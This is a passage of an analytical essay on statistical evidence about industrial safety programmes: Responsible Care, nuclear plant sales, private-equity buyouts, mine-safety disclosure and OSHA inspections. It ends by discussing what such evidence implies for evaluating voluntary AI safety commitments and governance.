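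Other instruments in the same draft are harder to defend. One was whether the company had been a member the year before, and another was whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Both predict membership very well, but both were also the company's choice. If a company joined because its pollution was hard to reduce, it was probably a member the year before for the same reason.

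Without any correction, members' toxic air pollution per employee was about 20% higher than at comparable plants. With the instruments, the gap shrank to about 5%, with a 95% interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The draft covered 2,735 plants. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and pollution intensity by 15.1%.

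Both published figures lie outside the draft's interval, although the programme, the researchers and the years were the same. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which plants to study, which instruments to use or how to measure pollution, and those choices seem to have mattered here at least as much as chance. The versions agree that the programme did not noticeably reduce pollution.

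### Accidents

To study Responsible Care's effect on accidents, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed something that led companies to join the program but did not itself affect safety. They used regulatory pressure over hazardous air pollutants, which federal law requires plants to control with especially strict technology. A company that emitted mostly these pollutants had to reduce them anyway, so it could join for the publicity and keep the program's promise to prevent pollution at little extra cost. In their data, a higher share of hazardous air pollutants in a company's toxic emissions strongly predicted membership.

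Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated two equations together, one for whether a company joined and one for whether a plant had an accident, and allowed unmeasured factors to affect both. They found that companies more likely to join for unmeasured reasons were also more likely to have accidents. After correcting for this, they estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plant-years and would have had 4.31 without the programme, a reduction of 69% (rate ratio 0.31).

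Matching members' plants with other plants that had similar observable characteristics gave a smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plant-years, or about 30% of the accident rate implied for members had they not joined. Matching cannot correct for hidden differences between plants. For the same accidents at the same plants, membership was associated with 42% more accidents in the raw data, about 30% fewer after matching and 69% fewer with the instrument.

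The 69% figure is also uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level, so its 95% interval includes zero. The average effect across all plants, members or not, was 1.8 fewer accidents per 100 plant-years, with a 95% interval from 4.0 fewer to 0.4 more. For fatal accidents alone, the estimated effect was smaller and not significant even at the 10% level.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran ran a separate model for accidents that involved fires, explosions, leaks or breaches of rules related to the code, which made up 212 of the 304 accidents in the data. That model implies that members would have had 6.70 such accidents per 100 plant-years without the programme, but the model for all accidents gives a total of only 4.31. The two figures can't both be right, because the total includes the accidents in the first model. Each figure comes from its own model with its own error, so the contradiction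 doesn't prove that the programme had no effect. But it does suggest that the models overestimate how often members would have had accidents without Responsible Care. Even 4.31 is nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants.

### Could regulatory pressure affect accidents directly?

The estimate depends on the assumption that pressure to reduce hazardous air pollutants affects accidents only by leading companies to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give several reasons to believe this. The required equipment burns or absorbs pollutants before they leave the plant, which is different from fitting guards to machines or preventing a build-up of pressure. Separate agencies regulate pollution and workplace safety, and they coordinate little. If lower emissions protected workers from cancer, the benefit would come many years later and would not appear in accident counts.

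These arguments are reasonable about equipment, but they fit poorly with the researchers' claim that Responsible Care prevents accidents by making senior managers pay attention to safety. A strict new pollution rule could do that too, since managers have to review the plant, hire engineers and replace old equipment. If such rules prevented some accidents this way, the model's estimate of Responsible Care's effect would wrongly include them.

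The error could also go the other way. Companies that emit mostly hazardous air pollutants may use more dangerous processes than their competitors, and a new incinerator could ignite flammable vapours. The model adjusts for industry, plant size, past safety inspections and how much a plant pollutes compared with its industry. But two plants can be alike in all these ways and still handle very different chemicals, so no test on the accident data could fully settle the matter.

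OSHA also introduced a major rule on process safety in 1992, in the early years of Responsible Care. The rule applied to both members and non-members, but it probably mattered most at plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. If members owned more of those plants, some of the reduction could be due to the rule.

Even the link between the instrument and membership has been inconsistent. Li and her colleagues expected it to be negative, because companies that must already buy expensive equipment may not want further costs. In the appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (2017), they fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010. Companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were now less likely to be members, but the relationship was not significant over the full period. The estimated effect of membership also changed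 sign. Members had more accidents than expected in 1995–2004 and fewer in 2005–2010, and neither result was significant at the 5% level.

In their draft, Li and colleagues had already found no significant reduction in accidents over 1995–2010. They thought Responsible Care might have worked only in its early years, or that other companies had caught up. By 2002 the trade association recognised that government regulation had caught up with the code. Either explanation may be correct, but an early effect that later disappeared is hard to tell apart from an early estimate that was too large.

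### Outside certification

From 2005 the association required every member to have an independent auditor certify its management system. Members had to be certified by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. This requirement suits difference-in-differences better than the original programme does, because companies that had joined long before the requirement was announced could not have joined because of it, although some could have left in response.

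Li and colleagues compared accidents at members' plants before and after 2005 with those at other chemical plants. In the 2014 draft, certification was associated with 0.09 more accidents per 100 plant-years (95% interval: 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more). Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plant-years over the whole period, so certification might have halved accidents or increased them by about three quarters. The published study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), used 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

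The interval is so wide because the draft had only 150 accidents in more than 20,000 plant-years of data. Members averaged 3.2 accidents a year in 1995–2004 and 3.8 in 2005–2010, while non-members averaged 5.9 and 6.0. Dividing the members' later-to-earlier ratio by the non-members' gives 1.18, with an interval from about 0.6 to 2.3, provided that the number of plants changed by the same proportion in both groups. With so few accidents, a study would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a 20% reduction from certification, and only about a 50% chance if certification had halved accidents.

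Li and colleagues concluded that certification put no additional pressure on members to improve safety, possibly because safety was already in their interest. Their data are compatible with that explanation but barely favor it over the possibility that certification prevented a quarter of accidents. Correcting for self-selection did not help distinguish the two. In the 2017 appendix, one instrumental-variable estimate for the original sample has a 95% interval from 18 fewer to 27 more accidents per 100 plant-years. Members had fewer than one accident per 100 plant-years, so the lower end of the interval is impossible, and the estimate provides almost no information about certification's effect.

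Separate estimates for each year showed a significant reduction in 2009. Members had no accidents that year, but they also had none in 2004, the year before certification became compulsory. Even if certification had no effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one of the six yearly estimates would look significant.

The draft also suggested that certification could still be worthwhile because it reduced emissions, a claim that relied on a 2013 conference paper. The later article, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average.

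### One programme, different results

| Study | What changed | Outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Membership | Yearly improvement in relative emissions, in points | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| King and Lenox, with fixed effects | Membership | Yearly improvement in relative emissions, in points | −0.070 | −0.148 to 0.008 |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, draft | Membership | Toxic air pollution per employee | +5% | −2% to +12% |
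| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Membership | Accidents per 100 plant-years, averaged over all plants | −1.8 | −4.0 to +0.4 |
| Li and colleagues, draft | Certification | Accidents per 100 plant-years | +0.09 | −0.44 to +0.62 |

Most of these intervals follow from the studies' coefficients and standard errors.

The research on pollution, taken alone, suggests that Responsible Care was useless or worse, but someone who read only the main accident study might recommend the programme to every dangerous industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers copy it, although according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran there was no empirical evidence at the time that any self-regulation programme had reduced accidents.

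The researchers argue that the results for accidents and pollution are compatible. A company that prevents accidents saves on liability and insurance, and closer attention from managers requires little spending. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment and brings little financial benefit when the law doesn't restrict the chemical. A voluntary code would then work where companies already had a reason to improve and needed a reminder. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the evidence that the code reduced accidents is weak.

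A moderate reduction in accidents, perhaps close to the 30% estimated by matching, seems possible, as does no reduction. It is much harder to believe that an unenforced code prevented more than two thirds of serious accidents, especially as later data do not show a steady benefit.

Another study suggests that the programme may still have achieved its original purpose. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined how much one chemical company's accident harms other companies. This harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. The reduction is good for the other companies, but it doesn't mean that fewer accidents happened, and it could even weaken the pressure on the industry to prevent them.

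Companies may also support a voluntary code because they hope it will prevent or delay stricter laws. If it does, neither members nor non-members are subject to those laws, and a comparison between the two groups will miss the accidents that the laws would have prevented. A code could therefore make members safer than non-members and still leave the industry more dangerous than it would have been under stricter laws.

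### Self-policing with a regulator behind it

Some self-regulation is more strictly enforced than Responsible Care. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that agree to monitor themselves and report their own violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that plants that committed to do this had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Such events are much closer to accidents than routine emissions are.

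Toffel and Short then divided the plants by their past record. They found strong evidence of improvement at plants that had complied with the law before, and no such evidence at plants with a history of problems. The programme seems to have done little for the plants that worried regulators most. However, a significant effect in one group and none in the other does not by itself prove that the effects differ, because the second group may have been too small or too varied for an effect to be detected. Regulators also inspected the previously compliant plants less often afterwards, so the programme may have freed inspectors to visit more dangerous places.

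Government inspections also look effective in Li and colleagues' data. Each OSHA inspection two to five years earlier was associated with 0.63 fewer accidents per 100 plant-years, with an interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. This would be a very large effect, given an average rate of 0.69. But accidents can prompt inspections, so the estimate could reflect plants returning to their normal accident rates rather than a benefit of the inspections.

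King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation works best when informed outsiders can punish bad behaviour. Their example is the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which had twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a plant. In one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. The political scientist Joseph Rees considered this body highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but he based this judgment on a case study, not a comparison of accident rates.

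### Voluntary commitments for AI

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for more outside checking than Responsible Care had in its first 15 years, because its signatories have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and we can't tell from the results on certification whether auditors make up for that.

Like Responsible Care, the accord specifies controls rather than results. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models as promised even if the monitoring misses the failures that cause accidents. A company might also meet every deadline with staff and procedures it already had.

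Evaluating the accord would be harder than evaluating Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 228 member companies, more than 1,700 others and 304 serious accidents, but could not exclude a zero effect at the usual 95% level. Only six companies met White House officials about the accord, and they include most of the leading American developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in the draft of their pollution study that almost all companies in other concentrated industries typically adopt a self-regulation programme at the same time, which makes its effect difficult to identify. The few AI developers that stay out of the accord are also likely to differ from the signatories in many other ways.

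There are also no reliable effect sizes for the voluntary AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Compliance scores, which rate how fully a company has kept its commitments, will be far easier to produce, but they don't show what the company would have done without those commitments. Suppose company A keeps 90% of its commitments, but was already doing all of those things before it signed. Company B keeps 40%, up from 10% before it signed. A scores higher, but the commitments changed only B's behaviour. A high average score across the industry could mean that the commitments worked, or that companies promised what they were already doing.

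Even the change from 10% to 40% is a change in practices, and its effect on accidents depends on which practices B adopted. If B published more reports but tested its models no better, its accident rate might not change. A score that weights every promise equally would count more reporting the same as better testing. To turn a score into an effect size, an evaluator would have to estimate how much the commitment changed each practice and how much each practice changes the accident rate.

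Scores that rely on public information have a further weakness, because they partly measure openness. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded and only 17% of those answered every question, which is about one in ten of the plants called. This poor compliance score came in the middle of the period for which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated a 69% reduction in accidents. The two findings could both be true, since a plant can refuse to answer a caller's questions and still maintain its safety equipment.

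## Does the way a company is governed change its accident rate?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran thought Responsible Care might prevent accidents by making senior managers pay attention to safety. Owners, profit targets, disclosure rules and boards also influence what managers pay attention to, so any of them could change a company's accident rate. The evidence only partly supports the common expectation that a stronger profit motive makes companies less safe. People expect this because precautions cost money now and the accident may never happen.

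### New owners for nuclear plants

For decades, regulated utilities ran the American nuclear industry. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) describes how, in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners depended on what their electricity earned on the market. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety.

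Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) lists fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for workers, and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction). Safety improved even though the sold reactors also generated considerably more electricity.

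Hausman's explanation is that a reactor in a competitive market is very profitable while it runs and loses that profit when a safety problem forces it to stop. Under the old pricing rules, a utility may have lost less from a shutdown. The stronger profit motive under competition would then lead to better maintenance.

The size of the improvement is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Half of the sales had happened by 2001, so it is odd that the result depends on two years so long afterwards. Hausman defended her work in a published reply, but she had already described her estimates as noisy because unsafe events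 are rare. The studies give only weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer, and little reason to think they made them less safe.

None of this measures the risk of a meltdown, as Hausman acknowledges. She assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster. But an owner pays the whole cost of a week's shutdown, while limited liability means it would pay for only part of a catastrophe. The profit motive could therefore work well to prevent shutdowns but badly to prevent catastrophes. Hausman also thinks her result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants.

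### Private-equity buyouts

Private-equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. They have a reputation for cutting costs, which could include spending on safety. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examines buyouts of American listed companies between 1997 and 2007. It matches each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compares injuries in the four years before the buyout with those in the four years after.

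Before the buyouts, the acquired workplaces had 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 (11% to 15%) relative to the comparison group, depending on the statistical model, and the reduction was significant at the 5% level in every model. Injuries that led to time off work or lighter duties fell by 7% to 13%, though the smallest of these estimates was significant only at the 10% level. Cohn told Buyouts, in *Take-privates may make companies safer*, that the researchers had, if anything, expected the opposite.

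New owners might have discouraged employees from reporting injuries. To check this, Cohn and colleagues looked at surprise visits by government inspectors, who write their own reports. Before the buyouts, inspectors found a serious violation on 33% of visits. After the buyouts, that share fell by a fifth to a third relative to other workplaces, so at least some of the improvement in safety is probably real.

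Employment also fell by about 13%, but the cuts were larger at workplaces with few injuries, and the remaining employees worked slightly longer hours. Neither change would explain a lower injury rate. If the new owners had automated dangerous jobs or moved them abroad, injuries should have fallen most in industries with a lot of routine work, which is the easiest to automate or offshore. They didn't, but Cohn and colleagues had no data on individual jobs, so they can't rule out that some of the most dangerous ones disappeared.

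The companies that private-equity firms bought probably weren't already becoming safer. Injury rates in the two groups had moved together before the buyouts, and the fall began only in the second year, about when new procedures would start to work. But the firms may have chosen companies with unusual room for improvement, which is harder to rule out. A buyer looks for a company it can run better, and the same owner might achieve much less at a company chosen at random. Buyouts of companies that were already private led to no detectable fall in injuries, although that sample was small.

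In health care, the results are the opposite. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites research in which private-equity ownership raised hospital complications by 25%, and in which nursing homes with such owners had 11% higher patient mortality. One possible reason is that an employer loses working time and pays fines and higher insurance premiums when an employee is injured, while harm to a frail nursing-home resident may cost the owner little. That would fit Hausman's account, in which owners prevent the accidents they pay for. Cohn and colleagues also cite a study in which restaurants got better health ratings after buyouts. The people at risk there are customers rather than employees, but a restaurant with a bad rating can lose customers quickly.

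### Pressure to meet profit forecasts

Injuries fell more after buyouts of companies that had many stock analysts following them and many short-term shareholders. Cohn and colleagues tentatively suggest that these companies had been neglecting safety to please stock-market investors. A listed company's share price can drop sharply after even a small shortfall in profit. When eBay's profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below analysts' forecasts, its share price fell by 22%.

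In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel tested whether this kind of pressure causes injuries. They compared companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, reasoning that a company that barely reaches its target has often strained to do so. The sample was 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to an account of the study posted by Metroforensics (2017). Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat its forecast. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12%.

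Among companies that just reached their targets, injuries were more common where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees produced more. The link between targets and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. One would expect these results if managers neglect safety under pressure but neglect it less when injuries are expensive.

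Companies that comfortably beat analysts' forecasts did not have the higher injury rate, which is evidence against the possibility that busy years raised both profits and injuries. A more serious possibility is that some managers are careless about both accounting and safety. Their companies would tend to land just above the forecasts and also have more injuries, and removing the forecasts wouldn't make the managers more careful. Another bias would make the effect of analyst pressure look smaller than it is, because a company that cuts safety spending and still misses its forecast is counted in the comparison group.

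Analysts may also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. In the published version, the association was stronger where a company's internal governance was weak. The lower injury rates are hard to reconcile with the buyout study, in which the companies that lost the most analyst attention improved the most. Perhaps analysts' questions make companies safer while their targets make them less safe, so the net effect could differ between companies.

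### Telling investors about safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by using the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks, to make listed companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mine-safety regulator already published these records on its website, so the requirement added almost no new information, but it put the records where investors would see them and made senior managers sign off on them.

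*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,168 mines whose owners were subject to the disclosure requirement with 8,321 mines whose owners were not, from 2002 to 2013. In the paper's preferred model, the rate ratio for injuries is 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.98. The interval accounts for the tendency of mines with the same owner to have good and bad years together. Citations for safety violations fell by about 11%.

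Minor citations fell as well, which is evidence that inspectors were not recording serious violations as minor ones to go easier on companies that now had to report serious citations to investors. Inspectors also have much less discretion over injuries. Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week, which a company would struggle to hide. They found no sign that listed companies had started selling more of their most dangerous mines to private owners.

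The explosion could have frightened listed companies into being more careful even without the law. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when another mining disaster led to a law that covered every mine. The two groups did not diverge then. One earlier disaster can't rule out this explanation, but the groups had also followed similar trends since 2002, and matching mines by size and type made little difference to the estimate for injuries.

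Christensen and colleagues think investors contributed to the improvement. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, share prices did not noticeably react when the regulator posted an imminent-danger order for a mine. After the Act required companies to report these orders themselves within four business days, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over the five trading days from the order. That fall was significant only at the 10% level, so embarrassment among managers may have mattered as much as the share price.

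The improvement came with a fall in productivity. The paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* both put the fall at 0.9%, but that figure is an estimate of how much labour costs rose as a share of revenue. The paper's results show that the coal mined per hour of work fell by about 7%.

This is the most convincing of the four main studies. Companies did not volunteer for the rule, and the study measured actual injuries across thousands of mines, with those of 151 listed owners forming one of the groups compared. It also tested a cheap, specific measure that a government could copy.

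### Boards and executive pay

Few studies connect boards, safety committees or executive pay to accidents. The research on directors' liability insurance mostly measured financial outcomes. Bradley and colleagues report in a draft that companies with more analyst coverage were more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts, but the draft's abstract gives no separate estimate of the clauses' effect on injuries.

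The buyout study has some indirect evidence on boards. Injuries fell no more where the new owners replaced the chair, added directors or put their own people on the board, and fell less where they replaced the chief executive. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that they had collected more data and monitored operations more closely after the buyouts. So the improvement may have come from better information inside the company, which outsiders can't observe as easily as a new director. But the interviews covered only some of the companies, and executives have a reason to give a flattering account.

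Cohn and colleagues also describe Alcoa, an aluminium producer that tied managers' pay to safety and made many small changes, such as a four-mile-per-hour speed limit for forklifts. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much the pay scheme contributed. Safety bonuses can also lead people to report fewer injuries, which is partly why Christensen and colleagues left minor injuries out of their data. An evaluation of safety bonuses would need an outcome that the people receiving the bonuses don't control.

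### What AI companies have changed

AI companies rely on safety frameworks, oversight boards, internal audits and public-benefit structures. A safety framework is a company's own rules for which safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. A public-benefit structure requires directors to weigh the public interest alongside profit. No study appears to have linked any of these to the number of incidents at AI companies.

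Two changes in 2026 would be natural subjects for a study of whether governance affects a company's accident rate. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI pledged to do the same.

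The mining study offers some support for embedded evaluators, but only if people outside the company learn what they find. Miners became safer after safety records reached investors, who could sell their shares. If evaluators report only to the company, investors can't apply that pressure, and the benefit depends on managers acting on bad news. Unlike mining companies, AI companies also have no duty to list their AI accidents in financial reports.

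Weakening the profit motive, as public-benefit structures are supposed to do, may not make companies safer. Injuries fell after private-equity buyouts, and nuclear plants seem to have become no less safe under owners with more to gain from profits. In both industries, however, an accident costs the owner money. An AI company might lose very little when its model gives a stranger harmful advice, so the nursing homes are a closer comparison than the factories. A public-benefit structure could help in such cases, but only if directors use the freedom it gives them.

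Caskey and Ozel's findings suggest that a company rushing to release a model before its competitors may cut testing, just as a factory rushing to meet a forecast cuts training. A framework that requires certain tests before release should matter most then, provided that managers can't waive them. If the 12% figure applied to AI at all, it would apply to frequent, minor accidents, since those make up most of the injury data.

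### Why a handful of companies cannot give an effect size

If every leading developer brought in embedded evaluators in the same month, researchers could only compare accident rates before and after, and they could get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose the accident rate fell by 30% over the next year. The evaluators might have raised it by 10%, perhaps because staff relied on them to catch mistakes, while new models lowered it by 36% (0.64 × 1.10 is about 0.70).

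It would help if some companies did not adopt a measure, but not enough. Suppose three of six developers adopt it, and the accident rate falls more at each of them than at any of the other three. This is the clearest ranking the data could produce. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so if the measure had no effect and adopters were chosen at random, they would have the three largest falls 1 time in 20 and the three smallest equally often. A result this extreme in either direction would therefore occur by chance 10% of the time, too often to meet the usual 5% standard. A researcher could get a smaller figure only by making assumptions about how much companies' accident rates normally vary, and six companies provide very little evidence about that.

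Data on more accidents per company would not solve this problem, just as data on more births per state did not solve it for malpractice reform. Cohn and colleagues could link workplaces to 244 buyouts of listed companies, spread over 11 years.

Anthropic made its February rewrite alone, so its competitors could serve as a comparison group. But, as in the malpractice study with only one reforming state, other changes at the time, such as a new model, could be mistaken for an effect of the rewrite. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to have embedded evaluators in the same month, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other. Both have also promised outside auditors under the White House accord, so even a company that stayed out of both arrangements would only help researchers estimate the combined effect of auditors and evaluators.

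## How much do effects differ from one intervention to another?

Barnard's argument for statistical work assumes that the effects of safety measures vary widely. If every measure reduced accidents by about 10%, nobody would need to study a new one, because 10% would be a good enough guess. Workplace safety is a good place to check this assumption, because economists have estimated the effects of several tools that American regulators use to prevent the same kinds of injury.

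### Random inspections

Because accidents can prompt inspections, the best evidence on the effects of inspections comes from workplaces chosen at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California. Relative to 409 similar workplaces, injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The comparison group was matched rather than random, because the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been eligible for random inspection but not selected. The US Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate.

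A federal programme allowed a better test. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA made yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software chose a random subset. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this random selection to estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over five years, a 9% reduction.

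The estimates of 9.5% and 9% are similar, but the same lottery has also produced a much smaller one. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports that the analysis the researchers had planned in advance found 3% fewer serious injuries at workplaces chosen for inspection. At workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, which implies a 95% interval for the 3% figure from about a 6% reduction to a very slight increase.

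The 4% is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not chosen. By the third year after the lottery year, the two groups' inspection rates differed by only 54 percentage points. Dividing 3% by 0.54 gives a reduction of about 5.6%. An extra year of follow-up and other changes to the model presumably account for the rest of the increase to 9%. Both figures come from the same lottery, but someone who saw the 4% and the 9% in two unrelated papers might conclude that inspections work twice as well in some places as in others.

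Studies can also disagree because their comparison groups get different treatment. An Institute for Work & Health briefing describes two randomised studies of targeted inspections, one with a positive effect and one with none. In the place with no effect, firms outside the targeting programme were much more likely to have had a recent inspection, so the inspections may have been equally useful in both places.

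### Choosing where to inspect

Johnson and colleagues then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections at different workplaces. They used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that inspecting those workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did. Inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were predicted to occur would have prevented nearly as many.

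In one check of the 2007 to 2010 lists, the simpler rule did slightly better. Assignment to inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted benefit. The standard errors were around 0.3, so the two rules could easily be equally good.

A doubling like this could occur even if inspections worked equally well everywhere. If an inspection prevented 9% of injuries at every workplace, it would prevent nine where 100 were expected and fewer than one where ten were expected, but the rate ratio would be 0.91 at both. The number of injuries is also much easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. In Johnson and colleagues' data, the models explained about 70% of the variation in injuries between workplaces, whereas nobody can observe the effect of an inspection at any single workplace.

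An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 in the years of the lottery, and Johnson and colleagues estimated that a serious injury costs employers, workers and the rest of society $53,529 in 2018 dollars.

| Estimate | Serious injuries prevented per inspection | OSHA's cost per injury prevented | Social cost avoided per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis planned in advance | 0.8 | $4,300 | $43,000 |
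| Published estimate | 2.4 | $1,400 | $128,000 |
| Published estimate, with the best targeting | up to 4.8 | $700 | up to $257,000 |

The figures omit what employers spent on fixing hazards, so they overstate the net benefit. Even so, inspections look worthwhile on all three estimates if the effect is real. The threefold difference between the first two rows wouldn't affect whether to keep the programme, but it could affect how much to expand it.

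### Press releases

In 2009 OSHA started to publicise serious violations much more widely. When an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in others), its staff were supposed to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied what happened at other workplaces nearby.

Workplaces with large fines differ from those with small ones, so Johnson compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, and Johnson found no sign in his 2017 draft that inspectors or employers had pushed fines to one side of it. Crossing the cutoff raised the probability of a press release by 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at workplaces in the same sector within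 5 kilometres. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per visit for each press release issued, a 73% reduction from an average of 2.3.

This estimate is imprecise. The standard errors in Johnson's appendix imply a 95% interval from a 19% reduction to a reduction of more than 100%, which is impossible. Within 50 kilometres, where there are many more inspections, the estimated reduction was about 30%, with an interval from 8% to 52%.

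Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. He explained the calculation to the trade magazine Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical press release, inspectors visit about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and find 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. So one press release improves compliance as much as about 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 inspections, or 194 with these rounded figures. Replacing the 30% with the ends of its interval gives a range of about 50 to 340. The 2017 draft gave a more cautious estimate of "at least 40".

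Per workplace, a press release has a somewhat smaller effect than an inspection. It seems much more powerful because it affects hundreds of workplaces at once. At $3,400 each, 210 inspections would cost $714,000, and even 50 would cost $170,000, so a press release is almost certainly the cheaper way to improve compliance. But OSHA can issue one only after inspecting a workplace and finding violations serious enough for a large fine, and only about 1% of inspections ended with a fine above the cutoff.

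The figure of 210 refers to violations, so multiplying it by 2.4 does not show that a press release prevents 500 serious injuries. Inspections seem to reduce violations by a much larger percentage than injuries. If a 48% fall in violations goes with a 9% fall in serious injuries, a 30% fall in violations would go with a fall of only about 6% in serious injuries. Johnson did find fewer serious accidents near publicised workplaces, but such accidents are rare, so their number is a less reliable guide than the number of violations.

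In Johnson's estimates, the fall in violations after a press release was about as large in the third year as in the first six months. At least over three years, then, the estimates don't support the objection of Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, who told Safety+Health that press releases might have a short-term effect but that he doubted they would have a lasting one.

### Real differences and noise

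Press releases seem to have reduced violations only where unions were strong. In areas with low union membership, crossing the cutoff had no effect on violations within 10 kilometres, while in areas with high membership it reduced them by 0.46 per visit. The standard errors were 0.16 and 0.15, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 (the square root of 0.16² + 0.15²). The difference of 0.46 is about twice that, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though not an extremely unlikely one. Johnson thinks workers with more bargaining power can make bad publicity more damaging to a careless employer.

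With many studies, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in results comes from true effects that differ from place to place and how much comes from sampling error. The between-study standard deviation, τ (tau), measures how much the true effects vary. If every study has the same standard error, s, the variance of the results should be about τ² + s².

Suppose ten studies of a safety rule find an average reduction of 10%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between their results, and each study has a standard error of 15 points. Then τ², the variance of the true effects, is about 18² − 15² = 99, so τ is about 10 points. More than two thirds of the variance between results is noise. If the true effect were exactly 10% everywhere, the results would still have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the best of the ten would on average show a 33% reduction. Ten studies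 are also too few to estimate τ well. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 29 points, so the rule's effect might be the same everywhere or might vary greatly.

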